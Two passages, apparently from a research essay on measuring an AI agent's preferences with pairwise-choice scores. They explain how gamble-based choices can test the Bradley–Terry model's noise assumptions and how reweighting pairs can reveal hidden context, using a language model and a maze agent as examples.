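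Gaps between scores show how strongly an agent prefers one option to another only if the noise in its choices has the assumed form. Choices between gambles provide a check. Skalse and colleagues show that if an agent maximises expected reward, its preferences between gambles determine the relative sizes of the gaps without any assumption about noise. Researchers could offer B for certain against a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise, then raise that probability until the agent switches to the gamble. The agent that values A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0 should switch at 10%, whereas its fitted scores imply 50%. Gambles are easy to describe to a language model, though its choice will also depend on how it treats probabilities. A maze agent would first need experience of mazes in which one object sometimes turns into another.

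If the choices mix several rules, the scores may not describe any of them. The best remedy is to record whatever might matter, such as the layout of the maze or the wording of the prompt, and fit separate scores for each condition. Researchers can also check existing data for signs of a hidden context by refitting the scores with different weights on the pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the scores should change only by chance. In the maze example, tripling the weight on the pair of the black cross and the red plus would reverse their order.
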